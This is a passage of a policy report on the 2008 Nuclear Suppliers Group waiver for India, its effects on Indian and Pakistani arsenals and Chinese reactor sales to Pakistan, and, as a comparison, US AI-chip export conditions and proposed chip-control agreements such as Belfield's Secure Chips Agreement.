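| India: separated reactor-grade plutonium outside safeguards | 3.7–7.5 tonnes (2007) | 11 ± 6 tonnes (start of 2025) |
| Pakistan: warheads | No comparable figure | About 170 (January 2026) |
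| Pakistan: separated weapon plutonium | About 0.1 tonnes (2010) | 0.62 ± 0.21 tonnes (start of 2025) |

The earlier Indian figures are from Tellis for warheads and Rajaraman for plutonium, and the Pakistani figure for 2010 is an IPFM estimate. Because these analysts used different assumptions, their estimates show only the general direction of change. SIPRI's own yearbooks are also hard to compare because the institute revises its figures every year. SIPRI (2026) states that the January 2026 data replace everything it had published before. Its figure for India rose from 180 to 190 in a year, which may partly reflect new information about old weapons.

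India's arsenal has probably doubled since 2006, but India did not need additional uranium for most of that growth. The plutonium that Rajaraman thought India might have separated by 2008 was enough for about 110 weapons at 5 kilograms each. The Dhruva reactor could have supplied most of the plutonium for the rest. Kristensen and Korda say India is adding missiles and submarines and putting more emphasis on longer-range weapons that could reach China. These plans would require more warheads regardless of the fuel supply.

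The plutonium estimate rose by only about a third in 17 years, and the increase is about the size of the uncertainty. Rajaraman's figures suggest that India's known weapon reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva, could account for the whole stock. In his low case, which assumes the reactors ran at half capacity, India had 440 kilograms in 2008, including plutonium still in spent fuel. If CIRUS continued at that rate until it closed, and Dhruva until 2025, India would by then have separated roughly 700 kilograms without using the power reactors, which is close to the current estimate of 730.

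At 5 kilograms per weapon, the estimated 730 kilograms of plutonium is enough for 146 weapons, not the estimated 190. India may use less plutonium in each weapon, or have more plutonium or fewer warheads than estimated. The discrepancy is too large for these totals to confirm or rule out modest extra production.

Pakistan received no waiver, but its plutonium stock grew much faster than India's, to about six times what it had been in 2010. SIPRI attributes this plutonium to four production reactors at Khushab. Pakistan also makes weapons from highly enriched uranium, so plutonium is only part of its weapon material. IPFM put Pakistan's arsenal at 120 to 130 warheads in the first half of the 2010s, compared with 170 now.

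A country can therefore expand its weapon programme quickly without imports under a waiver, if it decides to build the reactors. Kimball warned that growth in India's arsenal might lead Pakistan to enlarge its own. Pakistan did so, but it might have done so anyway because of its rivalry with India, and whether the waiver contributed cannot be determined from the totals.

### What India did with the released uranium

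India's estimated stock of weapon-grade plutonium can give false reassurance. IPFM, whose work SIPRI's table draws on, attributes all of it to two reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva. If India had secretly used released uranium to make weapon-grade plutonium in a power reactor, the estimate would not include it.

The Institute for Science and International Security (2015), an American research organisation, came to a slightly different conclusion, that India had produced a smaller amount of its weapon plutonium in power reactors. India could have made this plutonium before the waiver, since Rajaraman mentioned small contributions from the first fuel that Indian power reactors discharged, though he left them out of his calculation. The institute's finding therefore does not show that India made weapon material with uranium freed up by imports.

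There is better evidence that India has used its own uranium for electricity. CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre, reports that the eight reactors outside safeguards still run on domestic uranium and have a capacity of about 2,400 megawatts. India imports around 800 tonnes of uranium a year for reactors under safeguards, and it has opened more reactors to inspection than the separation plan required. NIAS's *Uranium in India*, an analysis from an institute in Bangalore, had considered these additional inspections likely if domestic production fell short. India would have had less reason to accept them if it had plenty of spare uranium.

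Outsiders cannot settle the question without knowing India's current uranium production, the fuel records of the eight unsafeguarded reactors and the output of its reprocessing plants. The IAEA cannot obtain this information through its inspections of civil reactors, and India keeps its stocks of weapon material secret. The evidence so far supports the critics' claim that the imports gave India more room to expand its production of weapon material, but not the claim that India did so.

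India can also use its growing stock of reactor-grade plutonium to fuel the Kalpakkam breeder and produce weapon-grade plutonium there, outside safeguards and without importing any uranium for it. Kristensen and Korda classify the stock as not directly available for weapons because India intends it as breeder fuel, although it could in principle be used in weapons. Dawn's *India's nuclear expansion source of concern for neighbours*, reporting on a study from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives a lower figure of about 5.1 tonnes and describes the material as a strategic reserve.

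## Did the waiver weaken the rule for other states?

In 2008 critics of the waiver predicted that it would lead to other exemptions. The NSG has not formally exempted any other state from its full-scope safeguards condition, but Pakistan has become an exception in practice. Since 2008 China has completed four power reactors there that the other members never agreed to, and has started a fifth.

### Chinese reactors in Pakistan

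In 1991, China contracted to build Chashma 1, Pakistan's first Chinese reactor, in Punjab province. By the time it joined the NSG in 2004, China had also promised to build Chashma 2, and the members accepted that project as grandfathered, according to The Washington Times (2010).

China apparently also gave them a list of the goods it still owed Pakistan under an earlier trade agreement, and said it did not intend to sell any power reactors beyond the first two. Hibbs (2011) reports this in *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*, citing people who were present in 2004.

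In March 2010 Hibbs, a nuclear specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, visited an industry exhibition in Beijing where a subsidiary of China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) displayed a list of its construction projects up to 2015. The list included two more reactors at Chashma. Until then there had been only rumours and unconfirmed claims by Pakistani officials. Two larger reactors near Karachi followed, then a fifth at Chashma.

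| Reactor | Construction began | On the grid | Position when China joined the NSG in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 1993 | 2000 | Already operating |
| Chashma 2 | 2005 | 2011 | Declared by China and accepted as grandfathered |
| Chashma 3 | 2011 | 2016 | Not declared, by Hibbs's account |
| Chashma 4 | 2011 | 2017 | Not declared, by Hibbs's account |
| Karachi 2 | 2015 | 2021 | Not declared, by Hibbs's account |
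| Karachi 3 | 2016 | 2022 | Not declared, by Hibbs's account |
| Chashma 5 | December 2024 | Under construction | Not declared, by Hibbs's account |

CNNC and Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission signed a cooperation agreement on Chashma 5 in November 2017 and concluded a $4.8 billion deal for it in 2023, according to World Nuclear News' *Agreement reached for Chashma unit 5*. Pakistan's nuclear regulator issued the construction licence on 26 December 2024 (PNRA, 2024). CNNC is providing 85 per cent of the estimated $3.7 billion construction cost, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Pakistan*.

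World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* (2025) lists six working reactors with a combined capacity of 3,262 megawatts, all from China. About four-fifths of that capacity is in the four reactors that China had not declared in 2004. India still has no working reactor imported under its waiver. Without an exemption, Pakistan did better at buying reactors because China was willing to lend the money and ignore the objections.

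Pakistan remains largely shut out of nuclear trade with countries other than China. It cannot make suppliers compete for its business as India can, and it depends on China for the price, the design and the loans.

### How far does an old agreement reach?

China and Pakistan presented the new reactors at Chashma as a continuation of their cooperation under a 1985 accord, according to World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship*. The guidelines exempt agreements that a later member made before adopting them, and they do not distinguish between a general accord and a contract for one reactor, so China could argue that the exemption covered the new reactors.

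Under this argument, a general accord from 1985 exempts any reactor that the two countries later agree to build. China could then supply Pakistan indefinitely, and the condition it accepted in 2004 would not restrict its exports to its main customer outside the NPT. Members presumably wanted to prevent this when they asked China what it still owed Pakistan. Commenting on a later sale in the Washington Free Beacon's *China, Pakistan Reach Nuke Agreement*, a US State Department official said the United States understood the terms of China's admission to rule out selling additional reactors to the Chashma complex.

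Hibbs and the official agree on what happened in 2004, but the group keeps its meetings confidential, so outsiders cannot check their accounts against a record. Even if China gave the assurance, the guidelines do not mention it.

China's case became weaker with each sale. Karachi is hundreds of kilometres from Chashma, so an exemption for cooperation at the Chashma site would not cover it. The Karachi reactors and Chashma 5 use the Hualong One design, which Chinese companies developed years after China joined the group. Russia had also stretched an old agreement at Kudankulam, but that agreement specified two reactors, and Russia sold India no more until the waiver allowed it.

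The United States wanted China to ask the group for an exemption for Pakistan, as the United States had done for India. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington research institute, suggests that China refused because the members might have rejected the application, and a sale after that would have been an open violation. By relying on the old agreement, China could at least claim to be following the rules. It also avoided conditions like those in India's waiver, which requires members to report the trigger list exports to India that they approve. The clause on old agreements requires no report.

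The Chashma reactors are under IAEA safeguards, so the sales meet the weaker standard of 1978. Like the Kudankulam sale, they probably weakened the rule more than they helped the buyer's weapon programme. Pakistan has separate, uninspected reactors and its own uranium for that programme.

### The other members' response

In May 2010 Hibbs told The Washington Times (2010) that NSG members were waiting for the United States to take the lead. Kimball urged the Obama administration to insist that the group discuss China's new reactor projects and rule them out. At the annual plenary in Christchurch that June, several governments, including the United States, asked China to clarify its plans. China replied vaguely that its exports would follow the guidelines, and many delegates took this as a hint that it considered the reactors exempt.

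China was more explicit a year later at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands. A diplomat who attended told Dawn that the United States and European countries expressed concern and asked for more information. China replied that its existing agreement covered Chashma 3 and 4, and "that is as far as they feel they need to go", the diplomat said.

Some newspapers reported this as approval. The Indian business site domain-b complained in *NSG clears Sino-Pak n-deal* (2011) that non-proliferation lobbies in the West had let the sale pass while looking for ways to undermine India's "clean waiver". The diplomat's account does not support the headline, because members had objected and China had gone ahead anyway, which the group cannot prevent. Hibbs thought the group's approach was drifting towards "a don't-ask-don't-tell policy" that would further erode its credibility.

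The objections continued for years without effect. The State Department official said that members had discussed China's cooperation with Pakistan at several plenaries. In August 2016 China again said its sales complied with the group's norms, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*. The Arms Control Association had just given China an "F" for export controls in a report card on non-proliferation.

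### Did the waiver cause the sales?

The sequence of events suggests some connection. China said in 2004 that it would stop at two reactors in Pakistan, the United States announced its plan for India in 2005, the group granted the waiver in 2008, and by early 2010 China was preparing to build two more. The Express Tribune's *‘Pak-China civil nuclear deal to be okayed by NSG’* (2010) reported that an expert quoted by the Financial Times thought the American agreement with India had probably emboldened China. Hibbs called the agreement a "game changer" for China and Pakistan. During the waiver talks, China had told the group that it favoured an exemption based on the principle of non-discrimination.

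There is also a good case that China would have sold the reactors anyway. It had been supplying Pakistan since 1991, long before anyone proposed to exempt India. Pakistan was an ally with a serious shortage of electricity and a target of 8,800 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2030. China's legal argument would have been available even if the members had refused India the waiver. It relied on a clause that Russia had used ten years earlier.

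The waiver's effect on the objectors is clearer. The United States had spent three years persuading other governments to make an exception for India, a friendly country that had nuclear weapons and needed power stations. It then had to explain why China should not do the same for Pakistan. It could reasonably answer that India had a much better export record than Pakistan, where A. Q. Khan had run his network, but that argument rested on the customer's record and no longer on the principle that every customer must accept full-scope safeguards.

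In the spring of 2010 the United States was also seeking China's vote in the Security Council for sanctions on Iran, so it had another reason to object quietly. The sales would therefore probably have happened without the waiver, although the waiver made them easier to defend and harder to oppose.

### Requests for common criteria

In 2007, before the group had decided on India, Israel tried to benefit from the American initiative by circulating a paper to members that suggested general criteria under which a state outside the NPT could qualify for nuclear trade. The paper did not request an exemption for Israel by name, but its criteria would have suited a country with good export controls and no intention of joining the treaty. The members did not adopt them, and Israel did not need to pursue the matter because it had no nuclear power stations to fuel.

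Pakistan has pressed harder. According to NTI, it demanded the same trading rights as India after 2008. It then expressed an interest in joining the NSG and three other export-control groups after the United States endorsed Indian membership of the NSG in late 2010.

Hibbs and two Carnegie colleagues, Toby Dalton and George Perkovich, proposed that the group set criteria that any state without full-scope safeguards could meet to qualify for civil nuclear trade. China and Pakistan could then make their trade legitimate, and the suppliers would get something in return. Hibbs argued that under the existing arrangement the two countries would go ahead without conditions.

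He expected fierce opposition from governments that regarded the treaty's definitions as fixed. Their objection has some merit. Once a country can qualify for trade by meeting a list of conditions, having nuclear weapons no longer disqualifies it, and other governments may conclude that the same applies to them. General criteria would also have taken away the special position India had gained. China had little reason to accept new conditions on sales it was already making without them. No set of criteria has won consensus.

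### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

The members tightened the rules on sensitive technology for everyone at the Noordwijk meeting where China defended its sales to Pakistan. They had been discussing the change since before the waiver, when the objectors sought a ban on such exports to India.

The old paragraph 6 asked suppliers only to "exercise restraint". Under the new text, in the IAEA's circular of July 2011, suppliers should not authorise the transfer of enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment or technology unless the buyer's government meets at least these criteria:

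- It is a party to the NPT and fully complies with it.
- It is not the subject of an unresolved IAEA report of a serious breach of safeguards, or of demands by the agency's board for further steps.
- It follows the NSG's guidelines and has told the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has promised the supplier not to use the transfer for explosives, to keep it under safeguards permanently, and to respect limits on passing it on.
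- It has agreed standards of physical protection with the supplier.
- It is committed to IAEA safety standards and the main safety conventions.

The buyer must also have full-scope safeguards and an Additional Protocol. Until it has a protocol, it can use a regional system of accounting and control instead. This suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other and have not accepted the protocol.

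India could meet most of the criteria on the list, but could meet the NPT criterion only by giving up its nuclear weapons. The rule applied to India because the waiver requires exports to India to satisfy all other provisions of the guidelines "as revised". Whenever the members change those provisions, they therefore also change what India may buy.

India had understood the waiver differently. Singh had welcomed it as opening the way to "full civil nuclear cooperation", and his government later insisted that the waiver contained commitments by both sides. On that reading, the suppliers had accepted India's promises in 2008 and then withdrawn part of what they had given in return. India could also argue that the new criterion, though worded generally, was aimed at India. Nearly every other country belongs to the NPT, and of the few that do not, only India had been eligible for such exports.

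The suppliers had the better case on the text, because nothing in the waiver promised India enrichment or reprocessing technology. Several governments had also said during the negotiations that they had no plans to sell it. France's ambassador said the French agreement with India did not include such transfers, according to the Congressional Research Service. India already had its own enrichment and reprocessing plants, so it lost little in practice. Even buyers that meet all the criteria should normally receive an enrichment plant only on terms that prevent copying.

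India mainly lost status, because the rule again treated buyers differently depending on whether they belonged to the treaty. India also learned that other governments could narrow its exemption without its consent, which gave it a strong reason to want to join the group.

The members could restrict India but not China because changing the group's guidelines requires consensus. China was willing to join a consensus that required nothing of it, but stopping the reactors at Chashma would have required China to agree to stop its own exports.

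### Reactions among NPT members

Campaigners such as WILPF said in 2008 that the waiver violated the NPT, and it departed from the 1995 promise that only states with full-scope safeguards would receive new supplies. The treaty's members had their first chance to respond together at the 2010 review conference. Its final document urged all parties to ensure that their nuclear exports were "in full conformity" with Article III. According to the Congressional Research Service, other countries nevertheless continued to expand their cooperation with India.

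A stronger statement was hardly possible, because review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus and every government that had approved the waiver belonged to the treaty and could block agreement. The same document encouraged treaty members to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" in their own export controls. The NSG now cites that passage in support of its work.

The next two conferences, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed document because of disputes unrelated to India. The 2015 conference broke down over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. The NSG still discusses the waiver at its own plenaries, but it did not raise it at the 2026 review conference. *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026), delivered there on behalf of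 the group's chair, described the group's recent work and did not mention India.

No state appears to have left the treaty because of the waiver. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, five years before the waiver. Iran has threatened to leave, but in response to sanctions and attacks on its nuclear sites.

Critics had also feared that treaty members would resist stricter inspections. About 90 states had an Additional Protocol in force when the group exempted India, and more than 140 have one now. Some important countries still refuse to adopt one. Brazil declared in December 2008, three months after the waiver, that it would accept no further restrictions under the treaty until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Egypt refuses because Israel remains outside the treaty. Both held these positions before 2008 and could justify them without the Indian case, though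 the waiver probably made their complaint of unequal treatment more persuasive.

Withdrawals and refusals would be the most visible signs of damage, but a government that becomes a little less willing to help enforce the rules, or to give up enrichment at a supplier's request, may never say so. Kimball's "disaster of historic proportions" has not happened in any form that outsiders can measure, but support for the rules may have declined more slowly without appearing in the record.

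### India's export controls

Defenders of the waiver had argued that India would become a more responsible supplier if other countries stopped treating it as an outsider. Their best evidence is its admission to three other export-control groups:

| Group | What it controls | India joined |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles, drones and their parts | June 2016 |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | December 2017 |
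| Australia Group | Materials for chemical and biological weapons | January 2018 |

All three groups admit members by consensus, so dozens of governments had to be satisfied with India's laws and licensing. Their approval is better evidence than India's 2008 declaration that it would follow the NSG's guidelines. Any state can make such a declaration, and neither the NSG nor its members check whether it is true, as the NSG explains in the history that the IAEA circulated in 2026. India's limited Additional Protocol, in force since 2014, also gives the IAEA information about India's nuclear exports.

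It is less certain how much of this India did because of the waiver. A 2004 Security Council resolution had already required every state to adopt effective export controls, and India passed its main law in May 2005, two months before the joint statement with Bush. But American support clearly helped India join the other export-control groups. In November 2010 the Obama administration said it would support Indian membership of those groups as well as the NSG, and few governments wanted to oppose that after accepting the waiver.

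India also faced an easier task there than in the NSG. None of the three groups includes China or depends on the NPT.

### India's application to join the NSG

India applied for membership in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later, on 19 May. The waiver already allowed India to buy reactors and uranium, but India said membership would bring the "predictability" it needed for its clean energy plans. Members can veto changes to the guidelines, so India could have blocked another revision like the one in 2011.

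The group lists factors that members should consider when a government applies to join. An applicant should be able to supply items on the control lists, follow the guidelines, have legally based export controls and support non-proliferation. It should also belong to the NPT, to one of several regional treaties against nuclear weapons or to "an equivalent international nuclear non-proliferation agreement". India belongs to none of these. Its supporters could answer that these are factors to weigh, not requirements, and that France took part in the group from 1975 but joined the NPT only in 1992. Opponents could reply that every current member belongs to the NPT.

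The question divided the plenary in Seoul on 23 and 24 June 2016. Members agreed only to keep discussing the "technical, legal and political aspects" of participation by states outside the treaty, according to World Nuclear News' *No decision on India's NSG membership* (2016). China led the opposition. *Balancing non-proliferation and commercial interest*, a Pakistani commentary in The News International, also names Switzerland and Austria as opponents, two of the six states that objected in 2008.

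China wanted the group to agree on common criteria for all states outside the NPT before it considered any particular applicant. At a special meeting in Vienna that November, China again called for a "non-discriminatory" solution, NTI reports. The proposal had some appeal for governments that disliked another exception for one country. It also protected Pakistan, because India could veto Pakistan's application indefinitely if it joined first.

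In December 2016 the press reported on a draft formula by Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had recently chaired the group and now heads the IAEA. It reportedly listed nine commitments for an applicant outside the treaty, including separating its civil from its military nuclear facilities, placing the civil ones under safeguards, bringing an Additional Protocol into force and promising not to test nuclear weapons. A state that joined in this way would also have to agree not to block other applicants from outside the treaty.

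The draft was written in general terms, but it resembled the deal India made between 2005 and 2008. India had already separated its facilities and had a protocol in force, while Pakistan had no comparable plan and would have needed years to produce one. The draft therefore appealed to India's supporters but was unlikely to satisfy China. Arms control critics thought its conditions were too weak, because India could claim to have met most of them without doing anything new. The group did not adopt it.

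Bano argued in a Turkish journal of international relations that relaxing the criteria would tie India more closely to the group. India would then share responsibility for the rules instead of just following them, but it could also veto any later attempt to tighten them, including for states outside the treaty.

In January 2019 China stated that India would have to sign the NPT before joining the group. This went further than its earlier demand for common criteria, which might have admitted a state that kept its nuclear weapons. The treaty would require India to give them up. Membership and supply are separate questions, but this was a stricter standard than China applied to its own exports, since it was building reactors in Pakistan, which had not signed the treaty either.

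In 2008 no objecting state wanted to be the last to refuse, but in 2016 China was prepared to object alone. The opponents also risked much less by delaying, because India already had access to the market and no American agreement depended on the outcome.

Some of the smaller states have since softened. In 2016 New Zealand's prime minister, John Key, promised only to "contribute constructively" to the group's discussions, as Oneindia's *Modi-Key talks* reported. In March 2025 Prime Minister Christopher Luxon acknowledged "the value of India joining" in a joint statement, during a visit on which the two countries also launched free trade talks. The opposition Labour Party accused him of abandoning a principled position, and said in Scoop's *Luxon Quick To Give Away Principled Position On Nukes* that New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and China had opposed India because it had not signed the NPT.

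In July 2026, after the trade agreement was signed, Luxon repeated the wording in narendramodi.in's *India-New Zealand Joint Statement* (2026). A month earlier, Slovakia had reaffirmed a "constructive approach" to India's membership, according to The Tribune's *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*. Neither country's wording commits it to vote for India, but New Zealand's is a notable change because the country held out longest against the waiver.

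These shifts do not change the result as long as China objects. The EurAsian Times' *China’s “Nuclear Veto” Remains India’s Greatest NSG Obstacle* casts doubt on whether even the liability reform of December 2025, which pleased American and French reactor companies, would help India overcome that objection. In late 2026, ten years after applying, India and Pakistan are still outside the group.

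## What conditions do chip suppliers and proposed AI agreements set for non-parties?

As of December 2026, no treaty makes the supply of AI chips conditional on membership or inspection, so no country is a non-party to an AI agreement in the way that India is to the NPT. Governments that control advanced chips attach conditions to exports, but each acts under its own law and can change its conditions when it likes. Agreements that would make such conditions a common rule have only been proposed.

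### The states that control advanced chips

Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Very few companies can make these chips or the machines that produce them. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Belfield (2024) places the important companies in the United States and in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan, which he counts as American allies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) describe much the same supply chain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival.

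| Supplier | What its companies control |
|---|---|
| United States | Design of most AI chips, mainly by Nvidia, and much of the software for designing chips |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, by TSMC |
| Netherlands | The only machines that can print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, made by ASML |
| South Korea | Most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need |
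| Japan | Silicon wafers and several kinds of chipmaking equipment |

Nuclear trade is less concentrated than AI chip production. Each dual-use item on the NSG's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is building its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. A buyer refused by the other suppliers may therefore be able to buy chips from China.

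The United States can set conditions for much of the chip trade alone because its export law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology. A chip made in Taiwan, for example, may need a US licence. Japan and the Netherlands restrict exports of chipmaking equipment under their own laws. In October 2023 the United States tightened its equipment rules, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. The suppliers coordinate, but they have no group like the NSG to agree common conditions for AI chips.

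### American export conditions since 2022

The United States has changed its conditions several times, and they have rarely had much to do with how safely a buyer develops AI.

| Measure | What a buyer's access depended on | Kind of condition |
|---|---|---|
| Controls of October 2022, extended in 2023 | Its location and the location of its headquarters | Political alignment |
| Authorisation for foreign data centres, October 2024 | A review of the individual operator | Conduct, mainly security |
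| Country tiers, January 2025 | Its country's tier, the size of its order and its security measures | Mostly alliance, partly conduct |
| Licences for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Matching investment in the United States | Commercial bargain |
| Tiered draft, early 2026 | The size of its order, inspection, government assurances and investment | A mixture of all three |
| H200 sales to China, January 2026 | Approval of the buyer, a limit on volume and a tariff | Commercial and diplomatic bargain |
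| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Its country and who would use the chips | Political alignment and risk of diversion |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, covering advanced chips, computers containing them and equipment for making them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The aim was to keep the most powerful processors from China. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, because Chinese buyers were obtaining chips through intermediaries. A Chinese company also needed a licence if it bought through a subsidiary abroad, and making its AI safer did not exempt it.

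The October 2024 authorisation was more open to buyers who behaved well. A data centre operator could apply for approval in advance and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) that it wanted to cultivate "trusted ecosystems for the responsible use" of advanced chips, where "responsible use" mainly meant keeping the chips away from foreign adversaries.

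### The country tiers of 2025

In January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a worldwide system of export controls, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into three tiers. Close partners such as Japan and South Korea would face almost no restrictions. Second-tier countries, including Mexico and Portugal, would face a cap on how many chips they could receive, according to International Business Times' *US Reverses Biden-era Export Controls On Advanced AI Chips*. Rivals such as China, in the third tier, faced the heaviest restrictions.

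Buyers could still influence their access. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule was meant to make advanced chips available to companies and countries "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations". Universities and other buyers placing small orders would not need a licence. But a country's starting point depended on how the United States ranked it, and even an alliance did not guarantee a place in the first tier, which excluded Portugal, a founding member of NATO.

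Companies and governments objected to the ranking. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025) complained of a "country-by-country quota system" that covered mainstream products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster. This slightly overstated the rule's reach, since small orders were exempt. Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025). Both had sales to protect, but the European Commission also objected to second-tier status for some EU members. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told senators that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they could not necessarily count on American AI, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*.

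The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. It said the tiers would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries. Mondaq's *Reversal Of Certain Artificial Intelligence Export Control Rules* (2025) reports that the controls on China remained and that BIS warned companies about the legal risk of using Huawei's Ascend chips. Since the tiers never operated, nobody can say whether the countries in the second tier would have accepted more security measures or bought from China.

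### Investment in return for chips

The next conditions were more openly commercial. Licences to supply chips to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates reportedly required buyers to match every dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home with a dollar invested in the United States.

Early in 2026 the Commerce Department drafted a rule that would have extended this idea to other countries. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule* describes three levels, measured in Nvidia's GB300 chips:

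- For up to 1,000 chips, the exporter would get quick approval.
- For larger orders, the buyer would need authorisation before the exporter applied for a licence. It would have to disclose its business and how it used the chips, and admit American inspectors.
- For 200,000 chips or more, under one organisation in one country, the buyer's government would probably have to negotiate with Washington and give security assurances. The operator would also have to invest in American AI infrastructure.

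Of these measures, the middle level came closest to item-specific safeguards in nuclear trade, because it tied inspection to a particular purchase. But the inspectors would have worked for the supplier's government and checked whether the buyer followed the export terms, not whether its AI was dangerous. The department withdrew the draft in March. Business Standard's *US withdraws draft rule that called for permits* reports that an official called the discussions preliminary.

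### H200 sales to China

China got access to better chips through a diplomatic bargain. In December 2025, after meeting President Xi Jinping, President Donald Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to approved Chinese customers. The H200 can train advanced AI models, but it was two generations behind Nvidia's leading chips by late 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then ended the presumption that the bureau would refuse such exports and introduced case-by-case review.

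Most of the conditions protected American interests. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the exporter had shipped to customers in the United States, and could not take factory capacity away from American orders, according to the Federal Register. A laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and the US government collected a 25 per cent tariff when they passed through the country. The buyer had to screen its customers to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, but it did not have to submit its AI models to any safety test.

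Washington approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chips, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended in October 2026. On 17 November it announced, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Offering chips gives a supplier influence only if the buyer's government wants them, and China's government evidently cared more about developing its own industry.

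### The rule on remote access

A company can use a chip without owning it by renting computing time in a data centre abroad. Chinese companies did this in South-East Asia, and for years the American government did not restrict it. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

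A rule in force since 19 November 2026 reverses that approach. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the data centre will not provide information about its customers, the exporter is presumed to know. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the control continues after delivery, so an operator that later takes on a large Chinese customer needs permission for chips it already has.

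The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unacceptable risk that buyers will pass chips on. The government can add more countries, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt in these five countries if they report every month, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Two data centres in Malaysia with identical security may therefore face different conditions if only one is owned by a company headquartered in the United States.

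Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also ended the 2024 authorisation for data centres and formally repealed the country tiers. The rule may face a legal challenge because BIS had earlier asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently believing it needed one. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures.

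### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield proposes two institutions modelled on the IAEA and the NPT. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for "frontier" AI, meaning the largest systems, which might threaten national security. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state not found to comply with those safeguards.

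The agency would first look at how a country regulates AI companies. A government might require them to assess risks before a large training run, protect the finished system against theft, report big data centres and submit to independent safety tests. Audits and visits to data centres would come later. Belfield would limit these to the largest clusters, where inspectors might open randomly chosen racks to see if anyone had tampered with the monitoring equipment. He warns that on-site inspection is politically difficult and could take years to agree.

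He sets out four phases for controlling the chips themselves:

1. Suppliers give each advanced chip a unique identity and record its owner in a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, would be enough to begin.
2. Each company in the supply chain takes responsibility for the chips it holds, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers build in security features. One would measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal, which shows roughly how far away it is. Another could disable a chip that no longer received an approval code.
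4. Members withhold advanced chips from states that do not take part in the agency.

Small purchases and chips for other purposes would mostly fall outside the agreement. Belfield estimates that the chips he wants to control make up less than 1 per cent of all high-end chips. Suppliers might also sell chips with limited networking to a non-compliant state, which could use them individually but could not easily combine them into a large cluster.

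A state that lost access could regain it by complying, after which the members would reassess its position. Belfield does not specify who would decide if the agency certified a country but a supplier still distrusted it. It is also unclear whether a state could qualify by accepting the safeguards without joining. He usually makes compliance the test, but his fourth phase excludes any state that does not participate in the agency.

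Belfield cites Article III of the NPT as his precedent, but suppliers read that article as requiring safeguards only on what they sold to a non-party. His proposal is stricter because its test covers a country's whole system for regulating frontier AI, which makes it closer to the full-scope condition that the NSG added in 1992.

### The MIRI draft agreement

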